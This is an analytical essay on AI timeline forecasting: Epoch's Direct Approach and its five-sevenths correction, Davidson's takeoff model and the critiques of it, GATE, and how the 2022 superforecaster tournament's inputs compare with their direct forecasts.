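The error in a language model's predictions, called its loss, falls in a regular way as developers scale it up. Barnett and Besiroglu took their scaling law from earlier work by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of adjustable parameters in the model, and D the number of tokens in its training data. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. E is the loss that remains however much the model is trained, because human text is partly unpredictable.

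The gap between L and E also measures how much evidence an average token carries that a machine wrote the text. A judge who starts at even odds and keeps reading accumulates this evidence until reasonably sure. If the gap halves, the judge needs twice as much text. For a judge who stops at 90% confidence, this works out at roughly

k ≈ 1.8 · s / (L − E)

Here k is the number of tokens the judge must read, which Barnett and Besiroglu call k-performance. The slowdown factor, s, accounts for people extracting evidence from text more slowly than an ideal statistician would.

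A forecaster picks a k long enough to matter and works backward to the compute required. In Epoch's chess example, a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a program from a human grandmaster. Hardly any game lasts that long, so the program presumably plays about as well as a grandmaster. For TAI, the corresponding task is scientific writing. Epoch's staff gave estimates centred on about 21,000 tokens for k and 53 for s. An ideal judge would then need about 400 tokens (21,000 / 53), so the gap must fall to roughly 0.0044, which takes about 10³⁵ FLOP under the scaling law. The largest training runs at the time used about 10²⁵ FLOP.

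This is an upper bound because a model can do a task well without imitating humans. A program can play superb Go in a style that is clearly not human, and training it to copy human quirks as well would make the training harder. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett presents the method as an upper bound on how hard the training is and does not claim that developers will train transformative systems this way.

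The bound is soft, however. It extends a scaling law across ten more orders of magnitude of compute, and Hoffmann's team fitted that law to internet text, not scientific work. The bound is also very sensitive to k. With Hoffmann's exponents, a tenfold increase in k requires about 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute. Epoch's 80% range for k runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which corresponds to 13 orders of magnitude of compute. Adding the uncertainty in s widens the range to about 18, only slightly narrower than the 20 that Barnett and Besiroglu objected to in Cotra's model. If the right k is 200,000, the bound is near 10⁴¹ FLOP, and the central figure of 10³⁵ is too low to be an upper bound.

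### How Epoch got dates from the bound

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* turns the compute requirement into dates much as Cotra's model does, but uses its own projections of spending, hardware and algorithms. Spending on the largest training run starts at $61 million in 2023 and grows toward a cap set as a share of world output.

Epoch reduced the probability that training TAI requires about 10²⁵ FLOP or less, because training runs of that size had not produced it. It also moved the whole distribution of requirements closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, because the Direct Approach gives an upper bound rather than a central estimate. Epoch multiplied each requirement's distance from 10²⁵, in orders of magnitude, by five sevenths, so 10³² became 10³⁰ and 10³⁹ became 10³⁵.

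The fraction five sevenths is a judgment. Epoch chose it because the bound is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if AI developers stay with systems like today's language models. Applied to 10³⁵, the correction removes about three orders of magnitude, which fits that reason. But it also shrinks the distance between 10³² and 10³⁹ from seven orders of magnitude to five. Epoch's distribution therefore got narrower, even though Epoch had just acknowledged a further uncertainty about how far below the bound the truth lies. Varying the fraction between simulation runs would have preserved more of the spread.

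With these settings the model gives a 57% chance of TAI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, with a median of 2029. The median was 2036 when Epoch launched the model in May 2023. Epoch added the correction for the bound that July and adopted faster growth in spending and algorithmic progress in October, so the correction explains only an unknown part of the seven-year change. The model's output now includes what would otherwise have been a separate adjustment, so anyone who moves Epoch's median earlier because "the Direct Approach is an upper bound" makes the same correction twice.

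Epoch offered the outputs as an illustration of what a well-informed extrapolation predicts, and warned readers not to take them as its authors' all-things-considered views. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, built on the same way of thinking, gives a later forecast, with a 47% chance of TAI before 2043. Even the slower, original version of the interactive model reached 50% by 2036.

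A reader of *A compute-based framework* objected that it used upper-bound assumptions as though they gave an all-things-considered distribution. The author denied this and described a personal distribution centred on about 10³² FLOP, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. Epoch's five-sevenths correction puts the middle of the range at almost exactly the same point, so a larger compute requirement doesn't explain the later forecast.

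### Two opposite claims

Forecasters use "upper bound" for claims that push timelines in opposite directions. An upper bound on the compute needed for TAI implies a latest arrival date, provided that compute keeps growing and is enough to produce TAI. If the model omits bottlenecks, its date is instead the earliest one, since TAI can't arrive until someone removes them. The model's probability of TAI by a given year is too low in the first case and too high in the second, where some people will also call it an upper bound.

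Suppose the bound is ten orders of magnitude above today's largest training run, and effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year. Taken at face value, the model predicts TAI in year 10.

One forecaster reads the compute figure as an upper bound, so the true requirement is between zero and ten orders of magnitude away. If every point in that range is equally likely, TAI has a 50% chance of arriving by year 5 and is certain by year 10. A second forecaster accepts the figure as exact but expects other obstacles to add a delay of zero to ten years, with every length equally likely. TAI then can't arrive before year 10, and the median is year 15. A third forecaster reads the figure as an upper bound and also expects the delay, and so has to add an uncertain delay to the uncertain time it takes to reach the required compute.

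| Reading | By year 5 | By year 10 | By year 15 | By year 20 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face value | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10 |
| Compute figure is an upper bound | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5 |
| Date is the earliest possible | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 15 |
| Both | 12.5% | 50% | 87.5% | 100% | 10 |

The last row has the same median as the unadjusted model, much like Cotra's decision to treat her result as a central estimate. But this match depends on giving the two effects equal ranges. If the delay can last at most four years, the median drops to year 7. The guarantee in the second row also holds only if compute keeps growing. If growth ends after eight orders of magnitude, there is a 20% chance that the requirement is never met.

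The length of the delay is hard to estimate. In the comments on Karnofsky's reply, one reader argued that training data and environments could easily be a bigger obstacle than compute, since nobody knows what data an AI scientist would need. Another thought money would solve the problem, because a company that spends $10 billion on a training run could spend a tenth of that on 2,000 professionals who build training environments for five years. The first reader answered that useful data is hardest to make for transformative tasks. Cotra's model doesn't settle this, and a forecaster's view on it could easily change the forecast by a decade.

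Cotra thought the dominant effect depends on the date. In passages that Karnofsky quotes, she expected her model to overestimate the chance of TAI in the very short term, such as by 2025, because a few years is too little time to build datasets, test systems thoroughly and satisfy regulators. She expected it to underestimate the chance by a date like 2075, because by then someone would probably have found a different path. Making both corrections would remove probability from the early and late tails, narrowing the distribution rather than widening it.

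Karnofsky did not follow that advice for the far future. The report gives 80% by 2100, and by Cotra's bounding argument the true figure should be higher. Karnofsky gave only two thirds, because his burden-of-proof discount was larger than anything he added for undiscovered paths.

Epoch's interactive model corrects for only one of the two effects. The five-sevenths rule allows for routes to TAI that need less compute, but the model still assumes that TAI arrives as soon as developers can afford the compute. Accounting for what the model omits would therefore mostly push its dates later. That could explain why the 47% forecast is lower than the model's, although I have not seen a breakdown of the gap.

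### Where inside the bound?

Even if an upper bound is perfectly reliable, the true value could be anywhere below it. Barnett wrote that this type of reasoning had convinced him of a "hard upper bound" of about 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and that his central estimate was between 10³⁰ and 10³⁵. If compute grew tenfold a year from 10²⁵ FLOP, it would reach his central range in five to ten years and the bound in fifteen. The bound is equally consistent with 10²⁷ or 10³⁹, so he had to choose his central range on other grounds.

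A forecaster with no other information could spread the probability evenly across the orders of magnitude. If 10²³ FLOP is known to be too little and 10⁴³ is enough, each order gets 5%, and there is a 50% chance that 10³³ suffices. This is a sensible default for an unknown number that could be of almost any size, but it is itself a prior, and it largely determines the forecast. It also makes the forecast depend on how wasteful a method someone happened to analyse. A bound of 10⁶³ would halve the chance for each order, even if it only reflected a more wasteful way to build AI that nobody intended to try.

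People who read Cotra's report as a bound still reached different timelines. Karnofsky's median was about forty years away, and he knew several people whose interpretations of the same analysis gave medians of fifteen years or less. *The Bio Anchors Forecast* describes the report as an upper bound on the time until TAI and counts it as support for its author's "short-ish timelines". These forecasters could accept every number in the spreadsheet and still differ by 25 years, because they disagreed about how close to the bound developers would have to get before building TAI.

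Yudkowsky rejected the bound itself. A calculation gives an upper bound on the compute needed only if the method it describes would work, and he suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky agreed that the exact GPT architecture might fail, but he thought something close to it was a strong contender and that decades of further innovation made the soft upper bound reasonable. Language models have since gone far beyond GPT-3, which favours Karnofsky, although developers have also changed how they train them.

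Even the evolution anchor, which seems the safest upper bound, can be challenged. It leaves out the environment the animals lived in, which might take more compute to simulate than their brains. In *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's*, a commenter accepts that Cotra hedges on this point but is dissatisfied that people use the anchor as an actual upper bound.

### The case for bounds

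The best argument for reading a model as an upper bound is that the modeler needs to identify only one route to TAI that would work, rather than the right route, as a pinpoint forecast requires. Cotra reasoned that once a route is affordable, somebody may well develop TAI through it "or any cheaper route". A new paradigm that needs less compute would make her median wrong without invalidating the bound.

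A distant bound can also hold despite sizeable errors in the model's inputs. Karnofsky's *Replies to Ancient Tweets* answers a critic who thought hardware was improving more slowly than Cotra had assumed. Cotra's report includes a run in which hardware efficiency doubles only every three and a half years and can never improve more than 10,000-fold, along with other conservative assumptions. That run still gives a 50% chance of TAI by 2100. Karnofsky wanted to know whether TAI this century deserves serious attention, and for that question the difference between a median of 2050 and one of 2090 may not matter much.

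He also wrote with a particular audience in mind. He thought most people start from the intuition that TAI is nowhere close and that they can ignore it, and a credible latest date gives them a reason to expect it sooner. He conceded that the report gives no such reason to change their minds to people who already expect TAI soon on grounds unrelated to biological anchors. A bound used this way can narrow the spread between forecasters, but only by making the later forecasts earlier.

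Barnett and Besiroglu offer a way to estimate the gap between the upper bound and the true requirement partly by measurement instead of judgment. Their method applies to any task that a system can learn by predicting the next step, so researchers could calculate the bound for tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, then compare it with the compute that mastering each game actually took. If the bounds were consistently three orders of magnitude too high, a forecaster would have some evidence for lowering the bound for TAI by the same amount. That evidence would be imperfect, since science may differ from chess in ways that matter here, but no comparable test supports Epoch's five sevenths.

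## Tom Davidson's takeoff model and Epoch's GATE: opposite corrections to similar models

Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson built a model that includes the speed-up from AI helping with AI research, which her spreadsheet left out. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) keeps her estimates of the compute needed to train human-level AI and adds the work that weaker systems would do along the way. Epoch's 2025 model, GATE, has a similar structure but models the economy more fully. The most detailed critique of Davidson's model argued for later dates, while a reviewer of GATE thought its takeoff was far too slow.

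### From one threshold to gradual automation

In the biological anchors model, AI has no effect until someone can afford all the compute it requires. Davidson adds a lower threshold, for AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that businesses could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year. The upper threshold is AGI, which he defines as AI that can readily perform nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. His best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, AGI requires 10³⁶ FLOP and the 20% system requires 10³², a gap of four orders of magnitude, though he considers anything from one to eight plausible.

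In small time steps, the simulation calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and, from that, the share of tasks AI can do in software research, hardware research and the wider economy. As AI does more of these tasks, algorithms and chips improve faster and a richer economy spends more on training, so the next step starts with more effective compute. Davidson also assumes that investors "wake up" once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, after which spending grows much faster.

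The gain from partial automation depends on how much the remaining human tasks limit output. If AI does a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the others, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). Under Davidson's best guess about bottlenecks, the most that output could grow, even with unlimited copies of the AI, is a factor of 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half of all tasks therefore multiplies output by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by 4 to 64. The full model lowers these maximums somewhat, because factories need machines and software researchers need computers for their experiments.

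Takeoff here is the time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, takeoff would last about 12 years if rising investment alone drove it, and automation shortens it to about five.

A wider gap between the two thresholds lengthens takeoff. If the AGI requirement stays fixed, it also brings AGI sooner, because useful systems arrive earlier and have more time to speed up research. So a forecaster who expects a slower takeoff than the model predicts can't simply move the AGI date later as well.

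### Why sources give both 2040 and 2043

Sources report different dates for Davidson's model because they refer to different runs.

| Run | Full automation of cognitive tasks | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Single run with best-guess inputs, in Davidson's summary | 2044 | about 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varying inputs | 2043 | 2.9 years |
| Best-guess preset on the model's website | 2040 | |

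The *Monte Carlo analysis* on the model's website gives a median of 2043.3. Cotra's model gives 2053 with essentially the same distribution of compute requirements. The 2040 date comes from the website's playground, where users can change the inputs. The most likely reason it is earlier than 2044 is that the playground lets developers make up for a smaller training run by giving AI longer to think about each task. Davidson found that allowing this trade-off makes his best-guess dates about five years earlier.

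The 2043 figure is the right one to compare with a stated forecast because it is the median of a distribution. Epoch, which wrote the code, also recommends the Monte Carlo results in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* as a good summary of the model's most plausible scenarios. Those results give a 10% chance of full automation before 2030, an 80% chance by 2070, and an 11% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100.

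In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested, partly in jest, that Davidson's date should be earlier. Davidson's model adds a source of acceleration to Cotra's, so Alexander argued that it should give an earlier date than hers, which she had by then moved to 2040. He therefore proposed finding some new consideration that would justify the mid-2030s. He also repeated his suspicion that forecasters fit their models to prevailing opinion, which at the time put human-level AI in the 2030s or early 2040s, though he added that Davidson may simply have a very good model.

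He compares a model output with a stated forecast. Cotra's 2040 was her own view, and Alexander notes that she had moved to it partly because Davidson's work convinced her. Subtracting years from the model's 2043 to get a date earlier than hers therefore counts some of the same acceleration twice.

### Davidson's adjustment to takeoff

Davidson adjusted the Monte Carlo results by eye to get his personal forecast for the length of takeoff. Both columns are conditional on AGI arriving by 2100.

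| Percentile | Model output (years) | Davidson's stated forecast (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 |

Davidson's adjustments almost entirely widen the distribution, because they combine two opposite corrections. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump. He also made takeoff about 30% longer, because developers have to gather data, deploy their systems and find new work for people. Stretching the model's distribution by 30% raises the median from 2.9 years to 3.8, and adding the ten points for takeoffs under a year brings it back to a little over three. The same arithmetic gives about 15 years at the 90th percentile, so his figure of 20 includes some further uncertainty about slow takeoffs.

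There was also a technical reason to widen the distribution of results. The simulations draw each input from between a conservative and an aggressive value that Davidson chose, so no input ever falls outside that range. But he thought he had overstated the correlations between inputs, which would make extreme results too common and partly offset the effect of the limited range.

Davidson gives no adjusted date for AGI in the report. He writes that the research raised his probability of AGI by 2060 but doesn't say by how much. But his list of the model's limitations shows which way some corrections would go.

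| Omission or simplification | Effect on the AGI date | Effect on takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Delays in deploying AI | Later | Slower, or faster if weaker systems face the longest delays |
| Delays in moving people to tasks AI can't do | Later | Slower |
| Sudden jumps in ability | Not stated | Faster |
| Training data and environments | Not stated | Slower if they are slow to expand, faster if they are quick |
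| Companies' reasons for investing | Not stated | Not stated |

Davidson did not expect long deployment delays in AI research or chip production, because neither is customer-facing and so both face less regulation and public distrust. He gave about a 6% chance of a large jump around human level, meaning more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. His adjustment covers ordinary testing and gradual release, but not an unusually large effort to slow AI down.

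Davidson's caveats don't settle which way to move the 2043 date. The two omitted factors with a stated effect on the date would both delay AGI, but he also knew of an input that probably made the date too late. Following Cotra's cautious assumption, he had algorithmic efficiency doubling every two and a half years, while most measurements in particular fields showed it doubling every one to two. He estimated that a more aggressive figure would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

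### Kannegieter's case for later dates

Trent Kannegieter's *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023* accepts the feedback loop between automation and research but gives five independent reasons why full automation should come later. Davidson encouraged him to publish it. Some of his arguments can be included by changing the model's inputs, while others would need new equations or an adjustment by hand.

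Kannegieter's argument about research efficiency requires changing only an input to Davidson's model. Davidson raises research effort to a power below 1, because additional researchers duplicate one another's work or can't divide it up. The default power is 0.7, so ten times the effort produces about five times the progress. Kannegieter cites Tamay Besiroglu's study of machine-learning research, which estimates the power at 0.02 to 0.13. He also expects uninformed investors and competing national programmes to waste a lot of effort. With a power of 0.1, ten times the effort produces only 1.26 times the progress, and the playground's date moves from 2040 to 2045.

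A commenter who made the same change found a delay of three years with his preferred settings and two years with the aggressive ones. Commenters also questioned whether the penalty should apply to AI assistance. If AI writes the code and each researcher works twice as fast, there are no additional researchers to get in one another's way. This argument seems right for AI assistants, but less clearly so for millions of AI researchers working in parallel.

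Kannegieter's doubts about economic growth also concern quantities already in the model. Davidson assumes that AI at least matches human output on any task it takes over. Kannegieter imagines a bank trader who earns $100,000 and brings in $150,000, and a program that brings in $140,000 and draws no salary. The bank would profit from replacing the trader, even though its revenue would fall. Displaced workers may also end up in less productive jobs. He suggests that when the model predicts a doubling of GDP, the actual increase might be a factor of 1.5, which would leave less money for AI.

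A modeler could lower the output per automated task and run the simulation again. Kannegieter doesn't say how many years this would add, and the effect may be modest, since he accepts that AI's share of spending can rise even if GDP doesn't. He also argues that tasks lose economic weight once AI automates them. Davidson's equations partly account for this, because unautomated tasks already limit growth in the model. An additional manual discount would therefore count part of the effect twice.

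Data quality is harder to include. Kannegieter expects AI-written text to pollute the web, copyright suits to restrict training, and publishers and professional bodies to withhold their material. A modeler could represent a general decline in data quality as slower algorithmic progress. But if medical organisations refuse to share the data AI needs to learn their work, extra compute may not help, and healthcare makes up 18% of US GDP. Davidson suggests a more complete framework in which developers could close the gap to AGI with more compute or better data. Without such a framework, forecasters have to guess the delay, and Kannegieter estimates only that it could be years.

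His argument about common sense rejects the model's main premise, that enough compute would have produced AGI with 2020 methods. He thinks deep learning can't reliably apply abstract principles to unfamiliar situations and that someone must make a breakthrough first. The model partly represents this view through the probability that AGI needs more compute than all of evolution used, which Davidson puts at 4%, down from Cotra's 10%. If a sceptic raised it to 20% and scaled the other probabilities down in proportion, the median would move from 2043 to roughly 2050. That change would still poorly represent a breakthrough that takes five years and then lets progress resume, which would require adding a pause to the model.

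Some of Kannegieter's evidence on this point is out of date. He cites a record of 31% on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles on which people averaged 84%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on the benchmark, and 87.5% with far more compute. Developers had changed their training methods as well as added compute, so he may still have been right that scale alone wouldn't be enough. Puzzle scores also don't show that companies can trust AI with safety-critical work.

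His last argument concerns Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC produces around 90% of the world's most advanced chips. He estimates that a Chinese invasion would set AI back 20 months while other firms caught up, and cites a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that put the chance of a full-scale invasion by 2035 at 40%, for an expected delay of eight months. Someone could add an invasion to the Monte Carlo by stopping hardware progress for 20 months in 40% of runs.

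### New inputs moved the date further

The 2025 re-run of the model moved the date in the other direction. In *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, John Crox, whose work was also the source of the later check on biological anchors, changed two inputs. Epoch's measurements implied that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original playground. At constant rates, effective compute would take 30 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude at 2.5-fold a year and 11 years at 12-fold.

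The other change rested more on judgment. Crox estimated that AI systems of late 2024 could automate between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks, and chose 2.5% as his central value. Davidson's model includes a rough estimate of how much more effective compute is needed to get from that level to full automation. Crox started from existing systems and added this gap, which lowered the AGI requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 10³².

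| Change to the best-guess preset | Full automation | Change in date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2040 | |
| Epoch's growth rates | late 2034 | 5 to 6 years earlier |
| Lower AGI requirement | 2032 | 8 years earlier |
| Both of Crox's changes | late 2028 | 11 to 12 years earlier |
| Kannegieter's research penalty | 2045 | 5 years later |
| Loss of TSMC | | 20 months later, if it happens |

Epoch's measurements therefore account for only about half of the move from 2040 to Crox's headline date of about 2030. That date is the mean of three scenarios, with full automation in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035. Crox calculated the scenarios partly outside the interactive model. In the central and conservative scenarios, he slowed the growth of compute by hand because he doubted that companies could keep paying for it. The model with both new inputs gives late 2028, and slowing compute growth makes the average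 later.

The growth rates are the best-supported part of this revision because Epoch measured them. They moved the date about as much as Kannegieter's largest quantified argument, but in the opposite direction. Davidson had warned about part of the error when he estimated that faster algorithmic progress would save two to five years. If he had stated an AGI date, that estimate would have been a good reason to put it before 2043.

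The estimate of current automation is much weaker evidence. Researchers can disagree about what counts as automating 2.5% of their work, and extrapolating from there to full automation relies on Davidson's original guess about how difficulty rises. Crox's conservative scenario assumes that existing systems can do 1% of research tasks and that eight orders of magnitude of compute, instead of six, separate 1% from full automation. Full automation then requires 10³⁵ FLOP, close to Davidson's original estimate.

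The effect of Kannegieter's research penalty also has to be recalculated for the new inputs. The penalty adds five years when the model predicts full automation in 2040, but only two with the aggressive settings, which predict it in 2027, because faster growth leaves fewer years for the penalty to act on. Adding five years to Crox's 2028 would therefore probably be too much, and a forecaster would do better to change the penalty and run the model again. The delay from losing TSMC, another of his objections, would stay about the same whatever date the model gives, since other firms would need about as long to catch up.

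### GATE and a reviewer outside its range

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that GATE, like Davidson's model, adds automated research to a compute requirement from biological anchors. In GATE's more detailed model of the economy, AI automates work, the work brings in money, and investors use the money to build more chip factories, which supply the compute for further automation. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that METR's own model and the AI Futures Model leave out this feedback from the broader economy.

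Ryan Greenblatt reviewed GATE's technical report for Epoch, which published his remarks as *Comments from Ryan*. He thought GATE handled the cycle of income and factory construction better than earlier models. But when he ran it on Epoch's website, even the 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median for takeoff.

He couldn't tell which parameters caused the difference. He also objected to how GATE models AI that outperforms people. He argued that further training might make AI systems better researchers as well as more numerous, and that very capable systems might build chip factories much faster or find a way to make computers without the existing supply chain. He thought GATE's assumptions effectively ignored superhuman speed and quality, and he called those assumptions "fatal". He also noted that the model doesn't separate the compute companies use for research experiments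 from the compute they use to train and run AI, although he believed experiments took the largest share.

Greenblatt and Kannegieter both questioned how much AI labour speeds up research. Kannegieter thought Davidson overestimated the contribution of additional researchers, while Greenblatt thought GATE underestimated the contribution of better ones. Both could be right, because a million average researchers might get in one another's way while a few exceptional ones find much better methods. But their corrections shift the forecast in opposite directions, so a forecaster who adopts only one needs a reason to leave out the other.

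Kannegieter could enter his research penalty in the playground and get a new date. Greenblatt suspected that he couldn't reproduce his view with any setting of GATE's parameters, though he wasn't sure. He had spent about three hours on the review and skimmed some sections, and one of his simulations never finished. He asked Epoch to add presets closer to the views of people like him, if that was possible in the model.

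If he was right about the parameters, averaging his view with GATE's output would be a poor remedy. His median is the takeoff speed that he thinks has a 50% chance of being reached or exceeded. If the 95th-percentile scenario marks the fastest 5% of GATE's takeoffs, that speed has less than a 5% chance in the model. Weighting the two equally would give a probability below 28%. To stay above 45%, he could give the model a weight of at most about 0.11. Such a low weight makes sense if the model omits superhuman research. But if he had only failed to find the right settings, he would be discarding a model that might have supported his view.

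## Model runs set beside direct forecasts: the 2022 forecasting tournament and Epoch's review

Cotra and Davidson each built a model, chose its inputs and then stated a forecast. In 2022, a large group of forecasters estimated quantities that correspond to some of the inputs to Cotra's model, and separately said when they expected advanced AI. Running the model with their estimates gives a date to compare with their direct answers, although the forecasters did not set out to adjust a model's output.

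### The tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-run predictions in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biosecurity, climate or existential risk in general. They worked in teams, exchanged written arguments, and could revise their forecasts until 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

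Three of the questions resemble inputs to the biological anchors model. The organisers asked how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost, how cheap a fixed amount of computing power would become, and how much more efficiently developers could train an image classifier than in 2012. The first two questions covered 2024, 2030 and 2050, and the third covered only 2024 and 2030. Only five or six AI specialists answered each question, compared with 31 or 32 superforecasters.

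### The forecasters' figures in Cotra's model

In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (2023), written with the institute, Rose Hadshar entered the superforecasters' median answers in Cotra's spreadsheet and left Cotra's other inputs unchanged.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
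| Compute cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Spending growth affects the result most. At the superforecasters' rate, the largest training run of 2050 would cost about $300 million, whereas Cotra thought a developer might spend $100 billion on one by 2040. Many of the forecasters multiplied current costs by a modest factor, while Cotra worked backward from what a company would pay for a transformative system.

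Some other differences come from how the questions were worded. The organisers asked for the retail price of a chip, but Cotra allowed for the two- or threefold discount that big companies get. The organisers also asked about image classification, a narrow task on which she expected faster progress than on TAI. When Hadshar lengthened the superforecasters' halving time for algorithms to 2.7 years to allow for this, the model's output hardly changed.

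| Inputs | Compute for TAI affordable by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

The companion post *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar) puts the superforecasters' median at about 2080. But with the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 35% chance by 2070 and 60% by 2100. A straight line between those points crosses 50% in 2088, so 2090 looks closer.

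Hadshar treats the aggressive and conservative rows as roughly a 90% confidence interval. Each row sets every input to the forecasters' 5th or 95th percentile. If the three questions were independent, the chance of all three landing that far out in a given direction would be about one in 8,000. The range is a 90% interval only if the inputs are perfectly correlated, and otherwise it covers more than 90%.

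### The compute requirement nobody forecast

The tournament had no question about how much compute TAI requires, so Hadshar kept Cotra's distribution, and she warns that the model is very sensitive to it. The superforecasters' figures imply that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that were enough for TAI, the slow growth rates they forecast after 2024 wouldn't matter.

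Another model run suggests how much this missing input could change the date. In *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, Hadshar put the same forecasters' figures for spending and algorithms into Epoch's Direct Approach model, which derives its compute requirement from scaling laws.

| Inputs to the Direct Approach | Median | TAI by 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's defaults in 2023 | 2036 | 70% | 76% | 80% |
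| Experts | 2052 | 49% | 65% | 74% |
| Superforecasters | 2065 | 38% | 53% | 66% |

(A caveat in the same post gives 35% and 46% for 2070 instead of 53% and 65%. Those lower figures can't be right, since medians of 2065 and 2052 require more than 50% by 2070.)

The superforecasters' median is 2090 in one model and 2065 in the other. The models differ in their hardware projections as well as their compute requirements, so the compute requirement may not explain the whole 25-year gap. The superforecasters did not choose the compute requirement in either model, so neither date is their own model output in the way that 2050 was Cotra's.

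### What the forecasters said directly

The institute also asked about AI timelines directly, during the tournament and in a survey over the following months. The superforecasters' median answers depended heavily on which milestone they were asked about.

| Milestone | Superforecasters' median answer |
|---|---|
| "Advanced AI": one system that passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test and three other tests | 50% by 2060 |
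| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% by 2030, 21% by 2050, 75% by 2100 |
| AGI: cheap AI can fully substitute for human labour, or transforms the world as much | 13% by 2070 |
| TAI: world GDP in some year is over 15% above its previous peak | 3.75% by 2070 |

The last two answers come from the survey, which 78 superforecasters completed. Experts gave higher figures in the same survey, 25% for AGI and 16% for TAI. The natural comparison for the superforecasters' 3.75% is the 35% that Cotra's model gives for 2070 with their inputs. The Direct Approach gives 53%, an even larger gap.

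### What the gap could mean

Hadshar thinks the superforecasters would be unlikely to accept the model's assumptions. If so, they had no output to adjust, and 35% is a calculation from some of their beliefs. The gap between 35% and 3.75% would be an adjustment if they had accepted the model and then discounted its result. In that case, the model's weight in the shrinking formula would be at most 0.11, even with a prior of zero, so they would have had to distrust the model almost completely.

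The superforecasters may also have expected TAI to require more compute than Cotra did. With their inputs, her model gives 3% by 2030. To get about the same probability by 2070, the whole distribution of compute requirements would have to rise by roughly as much as compute grows between those years. At the superforecasters' rates for prices and spending, that is a factor of more than ten thousand, and more if algorithms keep improving. Cotra's anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, so a sceptic could easily hold such a view. An input nobody had asked about would then explain the gap between the model's output and the direct forecast, without any adjustment by judgment.

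The different milestones can explain some of the gap. Cotra's model gives the probability that someone can afford the training run, while the survey asked about growth in the world economy, which would come later. But the model reaches 3.75% in about 2031, so delay alone would explain the gap only if the growth came almost forty years after that, an implausibly long wait. The survey's threshold is not especially high either, since growth of 15% a year doubles the economy in five years and Cotra's stricter definition of TAI has it doubling in two and a half.

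Question wording may explain some of the remaining difference, as it did in the 2023 survey of AI academics. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in the next round, in December 2024, the median date was 2042 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2098 for the automation of every occupation, still a gap of 56 years.

Some of the answers were inconsistent. The superforecasters gave a 3% chance of 15% growth by 2100 but a 3.75% chance of it by 2070, and AI specialists gave 5% by 2100 and 15% by 2070. The probability can't be lower for the later deadline, so if the same people answered both questions, at least some of them contradicted themselves. About 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. These inconsistencies are too small to explain a difference of 31 points,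 but they show that the survey answers are rough.

The teams' inputs already reflected some possible bottlenecks, so the gap may not be entirely a discount for them. Some argued that a shortage of training data would keep language models small and training runs cheap. Others thought a war over Taiwan, or a global catastrophe, might keep chip prices high. Lowering the resulting 35% again for a data shortage or a war would count those risks twice.

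### How the forecasts have held up

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute later scored the 38 tournament questions that had resolved. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI made on four benchmarks, while domain experts had given 24.6%. Superforecasters had also given a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July 2025. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, from October 2026, likewise found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most.

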